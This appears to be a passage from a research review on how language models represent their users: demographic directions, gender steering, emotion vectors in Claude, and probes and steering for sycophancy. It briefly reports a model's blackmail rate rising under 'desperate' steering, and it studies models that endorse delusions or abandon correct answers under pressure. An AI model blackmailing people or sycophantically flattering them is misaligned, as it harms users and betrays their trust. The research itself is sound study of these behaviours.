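Any large enough edit will change a list of films, so the effect of removing a direction needs to be compared with that of a random edit. Removing a random direction is too weak a control, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically accounts for only about 1/64 of a vector's length, and removing it changes almost nothing. The researchers therefore made the random edit as large as the real one. On Qwen3-8B with cues to race and age, exact removal of the race direction moved the plots by 0.079 and reduced race-related films by 0.060. The random edit moved the plots by 0.015 and slightly increased race-related films. At α = 5, the random edit also shifted the plots, so plot distance at that strength partly measures general disturbance.

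This matters for the comparison with an instruction to ignore demographics. The study reports that removal had up to 9.2 times the instruction's effect on Qwen3-8B, but that figure is for plot distance at α = 5 and divides a modest effect (0.055) by a tiny one (0.006). On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the films towards the stereotype. On Llama-3-8B, the instruction did better than removal when measured by the count of tagged films. It reduced the targeted share by 0.05 to 0.08 in four of the six settings, while removal did not reduce it at any strength.

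### Topic or identity

Removing a direction can show that it affects which films the model recommends without showing what it represents. A user who mentions Kwanzaa, an African American holiday, may get films about Black culture because the model represents the user as Black, or only because the conversation has mentioned Black culture.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to real chats and compared the models' advice. Conversation topics predicted the advice better than the users' demographics did. Where demographic groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360, while two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

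A direction derived from users who state their identity should contain less information about the topic, and the film study also tested removing one. On Qwen3-8B, removing the stated-identity direction for age reduced age-related films by 0.155 at α = 5, whereas removing the direction derived from indirect cues had no such effect. Stated and implied age may therefore share a representation in that model, though the edit was again far stronger than exact removal. On Mistral-7B, with cues to race and age, removing the stated-identity direction for race had almost no effect.

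In the earlier *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested conversations in which the topic suggested a different group from the user's own, such as when a user said he was a man and then asked about clothing design. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the model least affected overall, the probes assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

### Steering back to the stated identity

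Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights for the group the user had named. For men who had discussed stereotypically female topics, they measured how often the model gave "male" the highest probability after "I think the gender of this user is". They also made indirect requests, such as asking for a story about the user, and counted the answers that mentioned only the right gender.

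| Model | "Male" most likely, before and after | Only "male" in indirect answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% → 100% | 46% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% → 100% | 63% → 66% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 86% → 100% | 32% → 83% |

The first measure is easier to change because the researchers trained the probe on activations after that same sentence. On Llama, steering fixed the completion but hardly affected the stories and advice. For non-binary users, it even made Llama's indirect answers less likely to mention only the right group.

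Where steering worked, the researchers already knew each user's stated group and pushed the model towards it. This gave the model the right answer but did not improve the model's ability to infer it. The same method could probably make the model treat a woman as a man.

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. The researchers asked Gemma for a story about a male user's favourite hobby and steered it towards "male" with increasing strength. At their chosen strength, the story was about a man called Michael in his garden. At two and a half times that strength, the main character sat in his "working son", and at higher strengths the model endlessly repeated phrases about a son.

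For users who had not stated their identity, the researchers instead steered towards the probe's "no information" category. The probe had classified the introductions perfectly in the later layers, but this steering mostly failed and sometimes backfired. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, the share of Llama's indirect answers that named only that group rose from 34% to 42%. The probe may have learned to detect the absence of a stated identity, or the typical wording of an introduction without one. Adding its weights would then leave the evidence from the later questions in place, and making the model uncertain again would probably require removing that evidence.

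A direction can predict a user attribute perfectly and still work poorly for steering, while a less accurate one can work better. The control probes of Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) classified users slightly less accurately than the reading probes but changed answers more reliably. The Transluce decoders showed a similar mismatch between reading and steering.

### Neurons behind an inferred gender

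Arora and colleagues looked for individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to an inference about the user. In their examples, a user mentioned a preference, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asked for a Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the infobox up to the gender field, and the model filled in "Male".

They then estimated each neuron's contribution to that word by multiplying its activation by the approximate effect of a small change in that activation. To find neurons specific to one gender, they calculated how often a neuron contributed more in an example of that gender than in an example of another, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. One neuron in layer 24 of 32, which an automatic description links to gender markers, scored 1.0 for men. The best neuron for women scored 0.90, and several for non-binary users scored above 0.99, including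 one linked to LGBTQ+ identities.

These scores are estimates, and Arora and colleagues report no test in which they changed the gender neurons. They did run such tests on a question about state capitals. Suppressing the neurons for "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing a single neuron associated with capitals could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

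In the capitals example, which asked about Dallas, the researchers could separate neurons that represent Texas from neurons that promote the word "Austin". The gender result lacks this separation. The researchers traced contributions back from the word "Male", so a neuron that only helps to produce this word would score as well as one that represents the user as a man. They also found that the inference has no fixed token position, so it is hard to locate before the model writes it down. Changing the gender neurons while the same user asks for a training plan would test whether these neurons affect advice as well as the infobox.

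## Representations of the user's emotional state

A user's mood, unlike their age, can change from one message to the next, and the assistant's replies have their own emotional tone. A researcher who finds fear represented in the activations therefore has to work out whose fear it is, if anyone's.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this question. It looks for directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, and tests whether they affect the model's behaviour. It does not claim that the model feels anything.

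### Emotion vectors from stories

The researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. In a story about desperation, for example, a man takes his belongings to a pawn shop after his rent check bounces.

They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

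vₑ = (average activations for stories about e) − (average over all emotions)

Suppose the average activations in a toy model are (3, 1) for "afraid", (1, 1) for "calm" and (2, 4) for "happy". Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), from the "afraid" average gives an "afraid" vector of (1, −1). The researchers then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect something other than emotion. If only the second number varied in neutral dialogues, the "afraid" vector would become (1, 0). Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the language model.

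The vectors respond to emotions that a message implies without naming. For example, a message about 18 months of unemployment and an eviction notice activates the "desperate" vector. The arrangement of the vectors also resembles human judgements of emotions. Their main axis of variation correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis correlates at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity.

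Vocabulary alone could explain much of this, because a story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention a bounced check or a pawn shop. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well vocabulary predicts a story's emotion, using 709 stories that a smaller model had written from the same instructions. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur together. This method, which didn't use a language model to read the stories, identified the correct emotion out of 12 in 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple method of this kind to find a similar arrangement of emotions.

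The orderly arrangement of emotions doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, which had been trained only to continue text. The pleasantness axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, and at 0.48 even in the token vectors that enter the first layer. This arrangement is therefore poor evidence that a model keeps track of its user's feelings. Barenholtz suggests that better evidence would come from steering and from messages that change the situation but barely change the wording.

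### The present speaker and the other speaker

When a user's dog has died, both the user's message and a sympathetic reply will be sad, so a probe reading of "sad" could describe either. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone from the user's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended.

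Researchers compared the activity of emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message with their activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" vector was more active at the colon in all eight cases. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for readings at the full stop. Part of that difference may come from the assistant's usual warmth, which would raise "loving" both at the colon and in the reply. Even so, a researcher who reads emotions just before the reply is likely to learn more about the coming answer than about the user.

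To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers had a model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant had independently chosen emotions, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose words the model was processing and whose emotion they used as the label.

| | User's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
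|---|---|---|
| User's words | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's words | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker sets were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker sets. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no component in common. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker vectors.

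A probe for the user's emotions would have to switch vectors whenever the turn changes, because the user is the present speaker only during their own turn. In a toy model, let the present-speaker vector for "afraid" be (1, 0) and the other-speaker vector be (0, 1). While the assistant calmly answers a frightened user, the activations might be (0.1, 2). Projecting them onto the present-speaker vector gives 0.1, which misses the user's fear, while projecting them onto the other-speaker vector gives 2.

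The model seems to use the same two sets of representations for any two speakers, not just for a user and an assistant. When the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", they obtained very similar vectors. This similarity fits the idea that the model learned the representations from stories and dialogues before it was trained as an assistant.

The other-speaker vectors may also contain more than the other person's emotion. When the researchers steered the model with them after the greeting "Hi, Claude," the vector for a nervous other speaker produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help. What do you need?", and the one for an angry speaker produced an apology. But the present-speaker vector for "desperate" made the assistant itself plead to go to its son's school. Some of the steered replies made little sense, such as a welcome to a luxury car dealership, so these examples show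 a tendency at best.

The vectors' directions suggest the same mixture. The other-speaker vector for "angry" was most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (0.36) and "guilty" (0.34), and the one for "nervous" was most similar to "impatient" (0.33). A high reading for "the user is angry" may therefore partly reflect an upcoming apology. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some of this pattern could come from the dialogues, if the model that wrote them was better at portraying more natural pairs of emotions.

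### The Tylenol example

In another test, a user writes that they feel "really great", that they have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and that all their pain is gone. They ask for help getting more. The two versions of the message differ only in the dose, which is a safe 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other.

At the digit that differs between the two doses, the early layers show no clear difference in emotion. In later layers, the "terrified" vector from the stories is more active for the larger dose, and the difference is largest at the colon before the reply. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a similar pattern across a range of doses, with "afraid" rising and "calm" falling as the dose becomes more dangerous.

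The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the feeling they express cannot explain the difference. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain it either, because changing a 1 to an 8 would hardly alter an average of word vectors, and none of the 100 story topics concerned drug doses. The later layers must combine the number with the drug to represent something about the user's actual situation. This is better evidence of inference than high accuracy on stories written to convey an emotion.

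However, "terrified" doesn't describe the user, who feels great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading during the user's message as an assessment of the situation. In psychology, the related *appraisal theory* holds that people work out emotions by judging a situation, for instance how dangerous it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) probed models for such judgements and reports that they help explain how models infer an emotion from a described event. A model could represent an overdose as frightening without estimating that anyone is frightened. At the colon, the reading may also reflect the alarmed tone of the coming reply.

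The example also doesn't show concern for the user. The "terrified" vector came from fictional characters, and a thriller in which a character takes an overdose would presumably activate it too. Concern would require at least that the model's estimate of the danger to the user affects what it does, but the researchers only measured the activations and didn't change them. Even if removing the vector also removed the warning from the reply, the model might be giving the warning because people rate such warnings highly. The example is still a promising starting point for a test, because handing over more pills would please this user but harm them.

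### The search for a lasting mood

A direction that stays active for as long as a user is sad, even while they ask for a pasta recipe, could be used to follow their mood through a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one by training a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. Each text described how the character felt and then gave the character's words. The probe used activations from the character's own turns, and chance accuracy was 6.7%.

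| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 0.71 |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story featuring another emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

All five scores are well above chance. But when the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

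Accuracy fell to 0.39 on the neutral topics, probably because of how the dialogues were made. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the character's words after being given the character's real emotion, so traces of that emotion may have entered the wording. For the neutral topics, the researchers took existing dialogues and added only an introduction stating the emotion. Even the score of 0.39 need not reflect a lasting mood, since every later token can attend to the emotion named in the introduction.

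The model may instead look up a person's emotion when it becomes relevant. In 16 short texts, two people each felt a different emotion. When a later sentence referred to one of them, for example as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting state may be stored in the keys and values of earlier tokens, the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information. It could also take a form that a linear probe misses.

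A low "sad" reading during the pasta question therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information about the user's grief. That information may be available at an earlier token and return when the user mentions the funeral. Plotting the mood reading at every token would mostly show which phrases were emotional. A better tracker might record the mood whenever the user reveals it and store it outside the model. Another option is to append a sentence such as "I think the user is feeling", as the Harvard team did for age, with the same risk of prompting the model to infer the mood.

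*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) reports that the emotional tone of a text's opening stays detectable for hundreds of tokens. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true because activations can carry traces of an angry opening without representing that the speaker is still angry. A tracker that relied on such traces would keep classifying a user as angry for some time after they had calmed down.

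Activation on a single token is an unreliable measure of even momentary emotion. In Hollowell's study, for 90 of the 171 emotions, the token that most strongly activated the emotion's vector was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. The surrounding passages usually suited the emotion, but a patent for a combustion engine ranked among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Averaging activation over a whole message should be more reliable than using its peak.

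Users who hide their feelings pose another problem. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for emotions that the context implies but the speaker doesn't show, as when someone who has good reason to be angry says "I am not angry". Steering towards the one for sadness made a bereaved character say "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." These *emotion deflection* vectors have little in common with the ordinary emotion vectors, so a user who describes a painful divorce and insists that everything is fine might produce a low reading on "sad" and a high one on its deflection counterpart. In the tests on conversations with Claude, the signal was clearest in the assistant's calm replies to insults, where the vector for deflected anger was active.

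### Studies of emotion in open models

Studies of open models mostly examine which emotion a piece of text expresses. Zhang and Zhong used about 400,000 Reddit comments, some of which a language model had rewritten or invented to represent the emotions more evenly. Their probes distinguished six emotions and a neutral category with 72% to 81% accuracy across seven Qwen and LLaMA models.

Probing's advantage over asking the model shrank as the models grew. When asked, the smallest Qwen model identified 51% of the emotions, 21 percentage points below its probe, and the largest identified 79%, only 2 points below. However, the labels came from another Qwen model, so these accuracies measure agreement with that model, not with what the writers felt.

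*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found a small set of emotion directions that generalised to eight datasets in five languages. The researchers could also change which emotion a model perceived in a text while keeping the text's meaning. These results make it less likely that such directions only reflect how one language model writes English stories.

Errors in reading a user's emotions may also depend on the demographic group the model assigns to the user. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave models different demographic personas and found systematic biases in which emotions they recognised. The errors compounded for people who belonged to more than one underrepresented group. The study measured the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show where in the activations the bias arises.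 The results suggest that an emotion probe's accuracy for one group of users is a poor guide to its accuracy for another.

Finding emotion directions in a model does not show that the model uses them. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) derived eight such directions from Reddit comments for two small Qwen models. Using only a tweet's scores on these directions, a classifier could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. They then removed activity along the directions while the models themselves classified the tweets, and compared the effect with that of removing activity along random directions. They adjusted the removal for each tweet so that both edits changed the activations by the same amount.

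Removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random edit in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither significant after correction for multiple tests. As in the film study, removing random directions changes very little, so an emotion edit of the same size would leave much of the emotion information intact. The small losses therefore don't show that the models could perform as well without that information.

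Khan and colleagues, Zhang and Zhong, and Hollowell all worked with tweets, reviews, comments or stories, which have no assistant whose emotion could be confused with the writer's. A probe from any of these studies would need to be tested on both user and assistant turns before being used to monitor chatbot users.

### The "loving" vector and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined how emotion vectors relate to sycophancy. In their test conversations, the user says something very unlikely to be true, and a good reply disagrees without being unkind. One user says that their late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. The "loving" vector was strongly active while the assistant said that the user was "finding comfort in a pattern that feels meaningful to you". Its activation fell when the reply turned to the brain's tendency to find patterns.

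They then steered the model with several emotion vectors, at strengths from −0.1 to +0.1 of the typical length of the residual stream. These strengths are large enough to change the model's behavior. In one scenario of a separate test, on an earlier version of the model, steering towards "desperate" at +0.05 raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Harshness |
|---|---|---|
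| Towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" | Rises | |
| Away from "happy", "loving" or "calm" | Falls | Rises |
| Towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" | Mixed, depending on strength | Rises |

One user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With steering at +0.1 on "loving", it called the paintings a gift and told the user, "Your art connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding." At −0.1, it rejected the belief more bluntly and no longer suggested help with the anxiety. At −0.1 on "calm", it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

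In this example, the most loving reply was bad for the user because it encouraged a delusion. The less loving one was more accurate but left out useful advice. A high "loving" reading is therefore not a sign that the model is acting in the user's interest, and lowering it is a crude way to make a model more honest. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would.

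A comparison of Claude before and after its training as an assistant suggests that similar activation of "loving" can accompany replies that differ in how directly they challenge the user. A lonely user said they no longer needed their family's opinions because they had the chatbot, and asked it not to tell them to spend less time with it. The representations of "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both versions. The earlier version said it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern, while the later one began by saying that it needed to be honest and described the isolation as a warning sign.

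The steering results probably concern the assistant's side of the conversation. For most emotions, the story vector and the present-speaker vector gave similar readings, but they agreed much less for "loving" and "calm", so the vector's origin doesn't settle whose emotion it represents. But "loving" did appear in the assistant's own words, and increasing it makes the assistant more affectionate. An affectionate speaker may be more inclined to agree, so the results don't show that the model agrees because it has recognised what the user feels or hopes to hear. A more direct test would be to change the other-speaker vectors during the same conversations and measure whether sycophancy changes.

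There is behavioural evidence that a user's expressed emotion can affect a model's advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how strongly six commercial models endorsed premature decisions when the user was neutral or distressed, with the key facts held constant. Distress raised the average endorsement score from 27.9 to 41.8, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect varied widely between models. The score rose by 25.2 points for Gemini Pro but fell by a non-significant 2.2 for Claude Opus. A model that endorses a rash decision because the user is upset may comfort the user but harm their interests. However, the words that express distress could also change the answer without the model estimating the user's mood, just as a first name might change it without the model estimating gender.

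## Representations of the user's beliefs and of agreement with them

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think 18 − 12 is?" A model could represent that the user thinks the answer is 5, that the correct answer is 6, and that its own reply will or won't agree with the user. If it replies "5", it may have represented the correct answer and still agreed with the user, or it may never have computed the correct answer because the user had supplied one.

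When the user is right and the model agrees, the user's belief, the truth and the model's reply are the same answer, so a probe trained only on such cases could have learned to detect any of the three. Researchers therefore need cases in which the user is wrong.

### Belief and fact in stories

Psychologists test children's understanding of false beliefs with a story about Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, a child has to distinguish where Sally thinks the marble is from where it actually is.

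*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave stories of this kind to two 7-billion-parameter models and probed their attention *heads*, the parallel units within each attention step, which draw on different earlier tokens. Linear probes could separately read what the main character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering along the probes' directions also changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. But the representations of the character's belief changed with prompt variations that should not have mattered.

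Later studies traced how models work out what a character believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters change different objects, sometimes without seeing each other do so. The model first retrieves a label for the state a character believes an object is in, then uses the label to look up the word for that state.

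Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether these mechanisms are specific to reasoning about minds. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a matched story and measured how the answer changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, heads in layers 29 to 35 indicated whether a belief had diverged from the world, and heads in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads did this for an outdated photograph and for a copied variable in Python code. A direction derived from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from beliefs, but the belief direction had only 36% of the usual effect on code.

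A model could therefore register that the user's 5 differs from 6 in the same way it registers that a photograph is out of date, without representing the user as a person. The stories are also easier than the sum in that they state where the marble went, whereas the model has to supply the 6 from its own knowledge when the user has claimed a different answer.

### Whether a truth probe stays reliable

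A researcher might use a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones to show that a model represented 6 as the correct answer when it said 5. But the way such a probe rates the same answer can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on yes-or-no questions for Gemma 3 27B. They included cases where the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the probe would track the truth and not just the expected answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot promotes chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe rated false answers on these topics as more factual than true ones, while its ratings of basic science stayed roughly the same. This conversation was extreme, and a story presented as science fiction had a much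 weaker effect.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a related problem in ordinary question answering. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. Tran concludes that the score is associated with an answer's persistence, not its truth. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

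It is safer to test a model's knowledge by asking the same question without the user's claim. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this and kept only the questions that the model then answered correctly.

### When the user's answer takes over

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions. Seven models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often they switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

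To see when this happens inside the model, Wang and colleagues applied its final conversion step to the activations at every layer, a method known as the *logit lens*. This gives each option x a score l(x), which they rescaled:

decision score = (l(x) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If the four options score 2, 5, 1 and 3, the decision score of the last one is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The user's answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19. The right answer gained a strong lead in those layers when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but it never did when the opinion was included. So despite the paper's title, there is little sign that the right answer forms first and is then overridden. But the logit lens only shows which answer the model is moving towards, and the model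 may represent the right answer in another form.

The same study suggests that who the user claimed to be had little effect on the models. Claiming to be a beginner or a professor changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points, and the activations for different levels of expertise largely overlapped. However, first-person statements ("I believe") produced more agreement than third-person ones ("They believe").

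### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues classify replies by whether they match the user's claim and whether they are correct.

| User's claim | Model's reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

They treat praise such as "You are brilliant" as a separate behaviour, whatever answer comes with it. For each behaviour, they compute a direction by taking the average activations for replies that show it and subtracting the average for replies that don't.

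In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had little similarity to either at any depth. The separation between the two kinds of agreement may not show why the model agrees, because they differ by definition only in whether the claim is true. The later layers may simply encode that "18 − 12 = 5" is false.

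Steering is a stronger test in principle. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in the other behaviours averaged 1 point. But before steering, the model already agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A single direction for "agree with the user" would have had the same effect, since agreement with true claims could hardly rise. Steering away from genuine agreement has a similar problem, because sycophantic agreement could hardly fall.

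A test on common misconceptions avoids part of this difficulty. Without steering, 49.8% of the replies agreed with false claims and 6.2% with true ones. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was about 2.9. These ratios support some separation between the behaviours, but less than the arithmetic results suggest.

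The evidence that praise is separate is firmer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering on praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and the rates of the other behaviours by at most 7.9 points on average. Stopping a model from praising its users may therefore not stop it from agreeing with their false claims, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The "loving" vector in Claude, which also raised sycophancy, could be another influence.

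### A readable signal that rarely steers

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a question correctly and the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" without offering an answer of their own. The model then either keeps its answer or changes to a wrong one. In the running example, a sycophantic model would first say 6 and then change its answer.

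A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B separated the two outcomes with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect, while steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better. The table shows how often initially correct answers became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
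| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering in random directions produced about a third of the improvement on Llama, but none of it on Gemma. On two other sets of questions, steering the heads lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points. On one of those sets, a plain instruction worked as well as steering for Llama.

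The 99.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the labelled examples included the model's second answer, and a sycophantic one might begin "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies". A classifier given only these words might do nearly as well. If so, the probe's direction could detect an apology without affecting whether the model abandons its first answer. In one steered example, the model still apologised but kept its correct answer.

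The heads that best predicted sycophancy attended mostly to the user's doubt and to the model's own apologetic wording. Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with a "truthful" direction from earlier work. Steering along the truthful direction made the model more accurate but no less likely to give in to the user's doubt. Producing a correct answer and keeping it when the user objects therefore seem to depend on partly different representations.

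### Facts and opinions

A user can also press an opinion that has no correct answer, such as that schools should stop teaching subtraction by hand. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models represent giving in on an opinion the same way as giving in on a fact. They trained probes on one kind and tested them on the other, using activations from the end of the model's reply. They measured *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic case higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

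| Trained on → tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts → facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinions → facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions → opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Facts → opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Steering gave the same result. In Gemma, the steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each direction also affected the other kind of sycophancy. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the opinion direction changed Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19. Steering with two directions at separate strengths reduced Llama's opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined direction.

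The difference between the models may depend partly on how each one phrases a concession. If Gemma concedes facts and opinions in the same words, and Llama uses different words for each, probes that read the finished reply would show this difference. Baez and colleagues controlled for length, topic and the wording of the user's challenge, but acknowledge that other differences probably remain.

### A negative result before the reply

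Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a signal of capitulation before the model had written anything. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged the answers with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or an appeal to what others think. Qwen changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. Qwen gave way most often to simple doubt and Llama to the emotional appeal.

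The researchers read the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. To keep the topic from influencing the direction, they compared cases in which the model gave way with cases in which it held firm on the same question. They then checked the result in several ways:

- They tested each direction only on questions that had played no part in computing it.
- They repeated the analysis with shuffled labels, to see what score it would produce by chance.
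- They looked for a direction that certainly exists, the one separating conversations with a challenge from those without.
- They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score clearly above the shuffled ones.

A pilot with 52 cases shows why these checks matter. The direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to compute it, but only 0.53 on new questions. With 1,536 numbers per token and only 52 cases, some direction will separate almost any labelling. In the full study, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Only Qwen's score was above the level expected from shuffled labels, and only slightly. The researchers had planned to try steering only if a direction passed, so they did not test steering.

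The control direction scored a perfect 1.000 in both models, which shows that the code works. But an added challenge is a large and obvious difference in the text, so the control gives little evidence about whether the method could find a subtle one.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Size of models | Text before the reading | Best detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | 4B to 70B | Includes the reply | AUROC above 0.97 | Selective |
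| Genadi and colleagues | 3B and 4B | Includes the second answer | 99.6% accuracy | Mainly through some heads |
| Baez and colleagues | 8B and 12B | Includes the reply | AUROC 0.91 to 0.98 | Works, but transfers poorly in Llama |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | 1B and 1.5B | Ends before the second answer | AUROC 0.58 | Not tried |

The timing of the reading probably explains most of the gap. A probe applied after the model has written "You're right, it's 5" only has to recognise a concession, while one applied before the reply has to predict it. All four results could be correct if the decision to give way forms while the model is writing. The attention patterns that Genadi and colleagues found fit this idea, because a model that has just written an apology draws on it when stating its answer.

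Model size may also matter, since the negative study used the smallest models. Repeating its protocol on a 30-billion-parameter model, with readings both before and after the reply, would separate the effect of size from that of timing. The disagreement over steering is harder to resolve because the studies used different layers, steering strengths and ways of computing directions. A direction fitted to classify replies can also rely on information that the model never uses, as with the reading probes for age and gender.

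### Monitoring after training against the direction

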